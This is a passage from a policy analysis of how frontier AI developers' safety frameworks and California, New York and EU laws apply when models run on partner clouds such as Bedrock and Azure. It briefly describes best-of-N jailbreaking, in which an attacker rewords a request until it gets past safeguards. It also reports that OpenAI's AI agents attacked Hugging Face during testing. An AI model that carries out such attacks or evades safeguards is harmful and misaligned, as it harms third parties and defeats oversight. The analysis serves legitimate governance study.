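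Google can accept the risk of a model at a critical misuse level only if it has applied security measures "to the model weights" that reach the recommended level, or otherwise judges the security adequate. The rule doesn't distinguish between copies, so it can reasonably cover one on a partner's servers. A licensed partner would be authorised to hold that copy, but someone who stole it would not, and Google's security measures are meant to prevent such theft.

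However, Google implements security using "Google's common security infrastructure" and its own Secure AI Framework, a set of security principles for AI systems. A partner's data centre would not automatically have either. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, Google does not state that partners must have equivalent controls.

Google also has considerable freedom to accept security below the recommended level, as long as it matches what other models with similar capabilities or risks receive. If a host already had a rival's equally capable model on its servers, Google could accept the same protection for Gemini without showing that the host met Level 2+.

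Google tests "security infrastructure at Google" with simulated attacks and other assessments, and uses the results to improve it. The framework does not commit Google to testing a partner's security in the same way, or to obtaining the partner's own test results before handing over the weights.

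## Amazon and Microsoft as hosts, and the frameworks of xAI and Meta

Amazon and Microsoft host other developers' models and also train their own frontier models, and each has published a safety framework. Amazon's framework covers only models it developed, and Microsoft's seems to cover only models it developed or heavily retrained. This limits how far the two frameworks can fill the gaps that other developers' frameworks leave on partner clouds. For other developers' models, such as Claude, the hosts rely on terms of use, abuse detection and checks on new models. Their public descriptions of these measures do not link them to capability thresholds.

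### Amazon: models "developed by Amazon"

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but does not appear to have replaced it. The framework's central commitment is that "we will not deploy frontier AI models developed by Amazon" past certain thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The words "developed by Amazon" exclude Claude, even though AWS deploys Claude, in the ordinary sense, when it runs the model on Bedrock.

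Some other sentences lack those words, such as the rule that "models may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". Read alone, that rule could cover Claude, but it appears in a paragraph about frontier models developed by Amazon. Amazon also sends test results that exceed a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model, which for Claude is a team at Anthropic.

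A model reaches one of Amazon's three thresholds if it could:

- guide a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- help a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that use them
- fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon first tests the outer limits of a model's abilities. If the model has reached a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they are adequate, for example whether they stop malicious users from reliably getting dangerous help. Senior leaders then decide whether to launch the model, and Amazon publishes information about the tests in the model's documentation. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to one of Amazon's own reasoning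 models and follows an earlier report on Nova Premier.

The framework is less clear about limited releases. In the overview, Amazon promises that a model past a threshold will not be "publicly deployed" without safeguards, which might not cover a release to selected customers. In the section on testing, it promises more broadly that "we will not deploy the model". Amazon would therefore struggle to argue that a limited release of a Nova model was exempt.

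Amazon's listed safeguards do not depend on records of what customers do. They include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to behave safely, filtering prompts and answers as they pass through, and making the model resistant to malicious fine-tuning. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Bedrock does not store the prompts and answers of customers who use Nova models, but Amazon keeps those from its own Nova website. Amazon is therefore better placed to notice misuse that builds up slowly on the website than on Bedrock, even though it developed the model and runs both services.

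### Microsoft: models covered by frontier AI laws

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same title as OpenAI's second framework but is a separate document. The current version dates from February 2026. Microsoft first runs general tests of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it for specific dangers and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. It must reduce a high or critical rating to medium or lower before deployment. If it cannot, it will pause development and deployment.

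Microsoft runs the first tests on "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". Read literally, "any model" includes the most capable Claude and OpenAI models, which are well within the range that such laws address. But three other passages suggest that Microsoft meant only its own models:

- Microsoft runs the tests during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, as well as later. It cannot do this for a finished model that arrives from another company.
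- A separate rule covers third-party models that Microsoft "substantially" fine-tunes. That rule would be largely unnecessary if the framework already covered every third-party model that Microsoft hosts.
- Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

The last passage is the most direct, but it appears only in the parts on loss of control and harmful manipulation. The cloud industry sometimes calls OpenAI's models on Azure "first party" too, but the word "development" makes that meaning unlikely here, because Microsoft did not develop those models.

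The fine-tuning rule applies when Microsoft uses more than a third as much computing to retrain a model as its developer used to train it. If the developer has not disclosed that figure, Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Adapting a model to a company's documents or writing style takes far less computing. The rule would matter if Microsoft built a major model of its own from another developer's model.

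Microsoft's framework therefore probably does not cover the copies of OpenAI's weights on Azure. For models with a high rating, the framework requires encryption, restricted access to the weights and simulated attempts to steal them. Microsoft says these measures protect the infrastructure on which "its models" will run. It may well protect OpenAI's weights in the same way, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

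### What the hosts do about other developers' models

The exclusions matter because some hosted models would probably cross the hosts' own thresholds. If a moderately skilled attacker could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit unknown software flaws, the model would meet Amazon's definition of a dangerous cyber capability. Microsoft's framework gives a high rating to a model that helps a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of software flaws. If either company had trained such a model, its framework would have required safeguards and approval from senior executives before launch, but neither framework requires these when the company hosts the model for Anthropic.

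AWS's automated abuse detection on Bedrock enforces rules about what customers do with a model rather than what the model is capable of. Access to most models is broad by default. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers no longer have to enable each model by hand. They automatically get the "serverless" models in their region (those they can use without machines of their own) and can restrict them with AWS's standard access controls. Those controls help a company manage its own staff, but they do not establish whether the company should have a particular model. AWS can screen customers when a release calls for it, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber.

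AWS has also helped test another developer's safeguards. When Claude Fable 5 returned to Bedrock around the start of July 2026, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. The main aim was to keep attackers from using the model for deep research into software vulnerabilities. When the safeguards detect a prohibited request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

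This resembles the second round of tests in Amazon's framework, and Herzog's reasons for it included a responsibility to "the Internet and society as a whole". But Herzog did not mention the framework or a capability threshold, and did not commit AWS to testing future models. Herzog pointed to Anthropic's published response times for problems that people report after the release.

Microsoft's broader programme covers its role as a host more explicitly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a revised internal standard for the "models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy". Lagonsin's *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (2026) reports that the standard has separate requirements for each of these and for Microsoft's role in building or deploying them. Foundry is a platform, so the standard can apply to it even when another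 company trained the model. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That suggests an active process, but the total doesn't show how many reviews concerned third-party models or what would have led Microsoft to reject one.

Microsoft also scans "high-visibility" models for malware, backdoors and tampering before adding them to Foundry, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware, backdoors*, which traces the practice to a Microsoft post from March 2025. These scans protect Azure and its customers from contaminated files, but a model that passes them could still give good instructions for making a weapon.

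One sentence in Microsoft's framework may apply to hosted models. It prohibits customers from using "our generative AI services" to harm people, organisations or society. The rule depends on the service, not on who trained the model, so it plausibly covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure. It fits Claude on Foundry less well, because Anthropic operates that service.

### Claude on Bedrock, duty by duty

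Claude on Bedrock is a useful test case because AWS, not Anthropic, runs the service. In this example, the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with Amazon's framework, and adds relevant statements from other public documents. "Not stated" means only that the text doesn't assign the duty, though the two companies' unpublished contract may.

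| Duty | Anthropic's policy | Amazon's framework | Other public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's risks | Anthropic | Excludes Claude | AWS's red team worked on Fable 5's safeguards |
| Keep classifiers as robust as in 2025 | Anthropic, with no mention of hosts | Excludes Claude | Anthropic's 2025 report describes its classifiers as consistent across environments |
| Secure the copy of the weights at AWS | Anthropic, in general terms | Excludes Claude, but describes security across AWS | Anthropic requires security programmes and audits from vendors |
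| Watch for misuse on Bedrock | Anthropic, in general terms | Excludes Claude | AWS may run automated abuse detection |
| Suspend an abusive customer | Not stated | Excludes Claude | Anthropic may require AWS to do it, under the Bedrock terms |
| Repair a reported weakness by a deadline | Not stated | Excludes Claude | Anthropic has published response times for Fable 5 |
| Tell the other company who has been banned | Not stated | Not stated; Amazon plans to share threat patterns with other developers | Not stated |
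| Withdraw the model if AWS's safeguards fail | Not stated | Excludes Claude | Not stated |

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers "our frontier models". This scope depends on who developed the model, so it includes Claude on Bedrock. But Anthropic would need AWS's help to protect weights on AWS's machines or to investigate an incident in traffic it cannot see.

Amazon's framework is most informative about the security of the weights. In an appendix on its existing practices, Amazon says that the people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software on the machines. It admits only screened staff with specific approval, monitors them by video and other means, and keeps access records for at least ten years. These practices apply across AWS, so they should protect Claude's weights too. They would make theft by a single technician much harder, but they are less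 reassuring about the case Anthropic's critic raised, in which a senior executive helps the thieves. Amazon also does not promise Anthropic that it will continue these practices.

Responsibility for repairing weaknesses can be divided between Anthropic and AWS. If the classifier on Bedrock runs inside AWS's systems, AWS may have to install any update that Anthropic trains, and neither framework sets a deadline for installing it. Anthropic's published response times for Fable 5 apply to problems that people report to Anthropic, and they might cover the whole repair or only Anthropic's part of it.

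There is a reasonable case for leaving most of these duties to the developer, but it applies mainly to testing the model. Anthropic knows its model best, and only Anthropic can test it during training. If every host repeated the full set of dangerous-capability tests, the extra work would probably reveal little, and more people would handle the model before it had safeguards. These are not reasons for a host's framework to omit the filters, monitoring and physical security that the host itself provides. Amazon could keep its present approach to testing and still promise certain protections on Bedrock for any model past the developer's threshold.

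On Microsoft Foundry, fewer duties depend on the host because Anthropic runs the service and can update the classifiers and review flagged traffic itself. When the model runs on Azure machines, Microsoft still controls the buildings and the hardware, and its framework does not cover Claude's weights there. The remaining gap on Foundry is therefore mostly about theft, while on Bedrock it also includes misuse by customers.

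### xAI: "making available on the market"

xAI, which develops the Grok models, uses several terms for release and defines none of them. xAI (2026), in a framework that took effect on 30 June, covers risks from the "development, deployment, and release" of its frontier models. The same phrase appears in the August 2025 version by xAI. The 2026 text also commits the company to proceed with "the making available on the market" of a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

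Selling Grok through another company's cloud makes it available on the market in the ordinary sense, whoever runs the machines, as would a limited release for sale. Elsewhere, xAI writes that it tests models before "wider deployment" and as a condition of release "for public use", which might allow a few partners to have a model earlier. The rule about acceptable risk also covers development and use, so xAI could not avoid it altogether through early access.

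xAI comes closer than OpenAI to planning for reports from a host. It lists "downstream providers and other third parties" among the sources that might alert it to an incident. It also takes a model's "release and distribution strategy" into account when choosing safeguards, in the same words as OpenAI. One possible safeguard is to give only trusted parties, partners and government agencies a model's full abilities.

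Some of xAI's other safeguards would need the host's cooperation. A host that ran its own copy of Grok would have to include xAI's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each request) and xAI's filters for questions about weapons. xAI says that in an emergency it "may" revoke users' access or temporarily shut down "the relevant system", but it does not explain how it would do either on a system that belongs to another company.

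Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would host xAI's Grok 3 on Azure. A year later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* listed 13 model suppliers, including Meta but not xAI.

### Meta: from open weights to closed models

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in the version METR surveyed in December 2025, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta says it "will stop development". At the high level, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. This restriction therefore applies to any release, whether through an API, a partner cloud or a file that anyone can download.

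At the time, Meta was best known for its Llama models, whose weights it published. It then launched Muse Spark as a closed model and gave selected users a private preview of its API, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. Meta has not abandoned open weights completely, since Amazon (2026) includes Muse Spark Open among the open-weights models it compares.

Closed and open-weight models pose different problems for a release framework. If Meta sold Muse Spark through Bedrock, it could negotiate safeguards with AWS and refuse to supply the model if the terms were inadequate. When Meta publishes a model's weights, that one decision covers every company that might ever host the model.

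### What open weights change

Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and invited customers to run it on their own hardware or retrain it on their own data. The company offers the weights for download on Hugging Face under its own licence. Within two days, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed seven companies selling access to Ergo, six of them unconnected with Amazon's cloud. The hosts do not all run it the same way. Featherless, for example, accepts only about a quarter as much text at once as Bedrock does.

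Ergo is a frontier model "developed by Amazon", so Amazon's framework applies to its release. The six other hosts need only the licence from Amazon, and their services are hard to describe as new deployments by Amazon. Amazon therefore had to satisfy its framework before it published the weights, even for hosts it might never know about.

An open release of Ergo would have been difficult if the model had reached one of Amazon's thresholds. Amazon could still have relied on removing dangerous training data, training the model to refuse, and making it resistant to malicious fine-tuning, because these all shape the weights. But it could not have relied on Bedrock's filters, because other hosts don't have to install them. Its measures against theft would also have achieved little, since anyone could download the weights. The framework permits an open release of a model below the thresholds, but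 above them Amazon would need very strong evidence that people could not remove the model's safeguards.

The developer of a closed model can make safeguards a condition of supply and cut off a host that breaks its promises, but the host of an open model may have no relationship with the developer beyond accepting a licence. AWS and Microsoft could still scan an open model, filter its traffic and suspend customers under their own terms, but their frameworks don't require them to, because another company developed the model. A smaller host might have no framework at all. The host does gain the ability to test the model as thoroughly as it likes before offering it to anyone.

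Microsoft's fine-tuning rule partly closes this gap. If Microsoft downloaded an open model and fine-tuned it with more than a third of the computing used to train it originally, the result would come under Microsoft's framework as if it were one of Microsoft's own models. Below that level, Microsoft could accidentally weaken the model's refusals without triggering the rule, because removing safeguards can take very little computing. Microsoft's broader responsible AI programme would still apply.

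Open-weights models can also lower the standard for closed ones. Microsoft's framework considers how much a model would add to what people can already do with "currently available open-weights models". If a freely available model already gives the same dangerous help, Microsoft may give a new one a lower risk rating. Rivals' releases can similarly count in a model's favour under Google's and OpenAI's frameworks.

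## How California, New York and the European Union define deployment

California, New York and the European Union each legally define when a model counts as deployed. All three definitions cover a model that customers can use through a partner cloud. The legal duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model, so a host that only runs it has few duties. It is less certain whether giving the host the weights counts as deployment before any customer has access.

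### California: availability to a third party

SB 53, the California law in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. If that developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

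Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying", or combination with other software. Giving access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment.

Selling Claude through Bedrock is deployment under this definition because a Bedrock customer is a third party. A limited release is also deployment, because one outside user is enough. The definition does not depend on payment, who runs the machines or whether the public has access. The exception would cover a laboratory hired to test a model, and probably AWS's red team when it helped Anthropic strengthen the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

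SB 53's definition gives a clearer answer than Anthropic's policy does about the early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The test is whether Anthropic's partners had the model mainly to evaluate it, regardless of whether the access was "public". Finding flaws in their own software sounds more like use than evaluation. If it was use, and if the model was above the computing threshold, Anthropic deployed it when the first partner got access. Anthropic could reply that the early weeks were a trial of the model, and the outcome would depend on what the partners had agreed to do.

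### Handing the weights to a host

The example of Alder and Birch, the invented developer and cloud company from the start of this report, shows where the definition becomes uncertain. Suppose Alder sends Birch the weights on 1 March. Birch spends two weeks installing the model, and customers get access on 15 March.

The literal wording favours 1 March. Birch is a separate company, so it is a third party in the ordinary sense, although SB 53 does not define the term. Birch copies the weights onto its machines and combines them with its own software, and the definition covers both activities. SB 53 also directs that its provisions "shall be liberally construed" to achieve its purposes.

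There are also good arguments for 15 March. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that storing weights is different from deploying them. A developer that trains on a cloud company's machines has weights there before the model is finished, and nobody would call that deployment. The report SB 53 requires for a new model must also include the model's "release date". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis from September 2025, described this as a report "for each released model". Both phrases suggest a launch to customers.

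However, a report published on 1 March could give 15 March as the release date. Birch is also doing more than storing the model for Alder, since it has received a copy to run as part of its own business. The exception for evaluation probably doesn't help Alder either. Birch may spend the two weeks checking that the model runs reliably, but the main purpose is to sell it.

The handover therefore probably counts as deployment if Birch can run or copy the model for its own purposes. A contract that bars Birch from using the model before 15 March would weaken that conclusion, because the model would arguably not yet be available "for use". If the copy were encrypted and Alder kept the key until launch day, Birch would only be storing it. This is all inference from the wording, and California does not appear to have issued guidance on the point.

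The same reasoning distinguishes Bedrock from Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic itself operates Claude on Foundry, so placing a copy on Microsoft's machines does not obviously make the model available to Microsoft. Anthropic deploys the model there when customers get access.

### When the transparency report is due

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is sufficient.

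Alder's report is therefore due by 1 March if handing over the weights counts as deployment, and by 15 March if it does not. A cautious developer would publish before sending the weights, but that would reveal a model it had not yet announced, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer the later date. The difference matters little if installation takes two days, but more if a host has the weights for months.

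SB 53 does not seem to require a second report when another cloud company begins selling the same model, because the model is neither new nor modified. But OpenAI could still break SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework if it added a cloud company and ignored the framework's rule about changed deployment conditions.

### What a host owes under SB 53

Under SB 53's definitions, a company that only hosts a model is not its frontier developer, so the law gives it no duty to publish a report, write a framework for the model or notify anyone of an incident. Amazon or Microsoft is a frontier developer only if one of its own models crosses the computing threshold. It would then need a framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models". That phrase most naturally means the models it trained, so Amazon's framework, which covers only models "developed by Amazon", is consistent with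 the law.

Light fine-tuning probably doesn't change a host's legal position. The threshold counts computing from the original training run as well as later training, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. Adapting Claude to a customer's documents takes far less.

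Under SB 53, the developer remains responsible for reporting a "critical safety incident" wherever its model runs. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When the model runs on Bedrock, the developer may need AWS to tell it about an incident. SB 53 does not require AWS to do so, though AWS could report the incident to the state through the channel that California must provide for the public.

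Theft of the weights is reportable as theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone copied Claude's weights from a host's data centre but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not meet that part of the definition. According to the legislative analysis, lawmakers deliberately limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

### New York: the same definition from January 2027

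New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines "deploy" exactly as California does, with the same exception. The arguments about Birch's copy apply equally in New York.

New York's original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Because the act defined deployment broadly, this ban could have stopped a sale through any partner cloud. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according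 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, still differs from California's law. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. A developer that received a credible warning from a host therefore could not wait for certainty before reporting.

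The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. "Operating" could cover a model that a host runs in a New York data centre, even if its developer is elsewhere.

The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* may affect hosts directly. The bill prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. But the penalty clause allows fines of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, so read literally, the clause could apply to AWS if Anthropic had not filed.

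The act is better read as requiring only the developer to file, because it gives nobody else that duty. It also never defines a "large frontier model", which looks like a drafting error for a large developer's frontier model. The office that will administer the act, within New York's Department of Financial Services, can make rules and could settle the question. It may also consider requiring additional reports from developers, which could include information about hosts.

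New York's law also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for harm. If a host had switched off a classifier before an attack, the developer could argue that the host was responsible. The developer would still be bound by any promise in its framework to keep the classifier running.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

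### The European Union: placing a model on the market

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "placing on the market" in its rules for developers of models like Claude and GPT. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock would be a deployer, but Anthropic would not be one merely because it supplied the model.

The EU defines placing a model on the market as "the first making available" of it on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use" there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This includes supply to a distributor as well as to a final customer. The EU definition is a sensible guide to what xAI means by the same phrase in its framework.

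The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to large models. Their examples of placing a model on the market include making it available for the first time through an API, through "a cloud computing service" or as a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. A public launch on Bedrock in the EU is therefore covered, even if the developer has no service of its own there. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

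The EU definition depends on the location of the market rather than the machines. The final guidelines mention the EU market in every example, which the draft did not do consistently, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. If a host at first sells a model only to American customers, the developer has not yet placed it on the EU market. A French company's use of a data centre in Virginia could still count, though this is an inference because the guidelines have no such example.

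#### Who is the provider when a host resells

The Act's main duties fall on the "provider", whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". When AWS sells Claude as Anthropic's Claude, the provider is almost certainly Anthropic. In the Commission's closest example, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the provider. Under the guidelines, a developer is also the provider when it first makes its model available to a "downstream actor" on the EU market.

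Neither example exactly matches AWS, because a repository only offers files, while AWS runs the model for paying customers. But the definition depends on who developed the model and under whose name it reaches the market, and running a service changes neither. If a cloud company commissioned a model from another developer and launched it under its own brand, it would be the provider, and the Commission gives a nearly identical example.

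A host can also become a provider by changing a model. For the most advanced models, the Commission's test normally sets the limit at a third of the computing used in the original training. Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning other companies' models uses the same limits, and Microsoft probably took the rule from the Commission's guidelines.

#### The handover and later hosts

The argument that a handover counts is a little stronger in the EU than in California. Alder supplies the model "for distribution" when it sends the weights to Birch for resale, and the statement about downstream actors does not require that any customer already have access. If Birch will sell the model in the EU, Alder probably places it on the market on 1 March. Alder could argue that the Commission's cloud example refers to a model made available "via" the service, which happens on 15 March. If Birch receives the weights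 in the United States for sale there, the EU date comes later.

Only the first supply of a model counts as placing it on the market, so adding a second host does not restart the process. But the duties to assess and reduce risk last for the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission describes as its development, market availability and use. These duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and its physical infrastructure". When AWS holds a copy of Claude, that infrastructure naturally includes AWS's data centre, so Anthropic would have to satisfy itself that security is adequate in buildings it does not own.

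#### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP, a company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing the model's systemic risks and the measures against them before placing the model on the market. If the handover to Birch is the first supply, Alder must submit its Model Report before transferring the weights.

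According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must carry out the chapter's risk process before major deployment decisions, such as an EU release or a significant update. CSET's examples do not include adding a host. Adding one could still be a major decision if the new service had weaker safeguards, though a company might disagree.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. BCLP gives a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and does not mention injury. If weights were stolen from a host, a signatory could therefore have to report the theft in the EU long before it had to in California.

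### Four situations under each law

The table covers the first release of a model large enough for each law to apply. Answers marked "text" follow directly from a law or the Commission's guidelines, and those marked "inference" depend on the arguments above.

| Situation | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sale on a partner cloud | Deployed (text) | Deployed (text), if the model has the required link to New York | Placed on the market, if sold in the EU (text) |
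| Limited release through a partner cloud | Deployed, unless mainly for developing or evaluating the model (text) | Same as California | Placed on the market, if the supply is commercial and in the EU (inference) |
| Transfer of weights to a host before launch | Probably deployed, if the host can run or copy the model (inference) | Same as California | Probably placed on the market, if the host will sell it in the EU (inference) |
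| Use by the developer's own staff only | Not deployed (text) | Not deployed (text) | Usually not placed on the market, with exceptions (text) |

Staff use has legal consequences even where it isn't deployment. California and New York require large developers to submit regularly to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban might have placed it on the market without selling it to anyone.

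### How far the laws tighten a vague framework

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis.

The legal definition of "deploy" applies only "for purposes of" SB 53, so it does not automatically replace the word in a company's framework. But it does apply to the law's requirement that the framework describe how the developer reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". A framework that described this review only for the developer's own API would omit part of what the law requires. OpenAI would have to cover its models on Azure even if it argued that Microsoft, not OpenAI, "deploys" them there, because OpenAI still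 made the models available to a third party.

The law does much less to improve the content of that review. The committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could write that it considers each distribution channel and applies safeguards as appropriate. The attorney general could then show a violation if the developer had never considered Bedrock, but would find it hard to show one if it had considered Bedrock and accepted weaker monitoring. If the developer had instead promised identical classifiers on every cloud, one missing classifier could be a violation. The law thus gives companies some reason to write their promises about hosts in general terms.

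SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", but it doesn't settle whether that phrase includes a host's copy after launch. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same phrase. SB 53 does specify protection against "internal or external parties", so a framework cannot ignore theft by a host's staff merely because they work for another company.

The ban on misleading statements may matter more for partner clouds than the duty to follow the framework. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. A false claim about safeguards on Bedrock could break this rule even if it appeared only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption might protect a developer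 that relied on a host's assurances, at least until the developer had reason to doubt them.

EU law depends less on what a company has promised. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not their frameworks mention partner clouds, and they can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the Act a better basis than SB 53 for challenging weak safeguards on a host's service, although the Commission would still have to decide what level of protection is adequate. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

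#### Enforcement so far

The public disputes about SB 53 have concerned OpenAI's own conduct rather than a partner cloud. In February 2026, a watchdog group argued that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The second complaint shows how outsiders can use the law by comparing a specific promise with what the company published. They would find this harder for a promise about a host's classifiers, which they cannot see.

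California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of obstructing the investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

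The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A state can therefore try to hold a developer to its safety promises without relying on SB 53. The same approach could work against a developer that misdescribed its safeguards on a partner cloud, but the court has not yet decided whether it works against OpenAI.

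The attack happened during testing, before any release, so it will not clarify what "deploy" means. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

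California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. These include "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "deploy", so it will probably take an amendment, guidance from the attorney general or a lawsuit to settle when handing a model to a cloud host counts as deployment.

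## The 2026 data retention rule for Claude on partner clouds

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required customers to let their prompts and the models' answers be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on Anthropic's own services and on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, even for customers who had been using Claude with zero data retention. Anthropic has since relaxed it for some of those customers. The rule shows that a developer can extend a safeguard to partner clouds. But it rests on contracts and product terms, and Anthropic doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy in its help pages about the rule.

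### Why Anthropic wanted the traffic kept

Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion can also look harmless one request at a time. Under zero data retention, no exchange is kept long enough to compare it with the next.

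Anthropic later added stolen credentials to the list. If a thief uses a real company's account, the main clue may be unusual activity, which nobody can recognise without a record of the account's usual activity.

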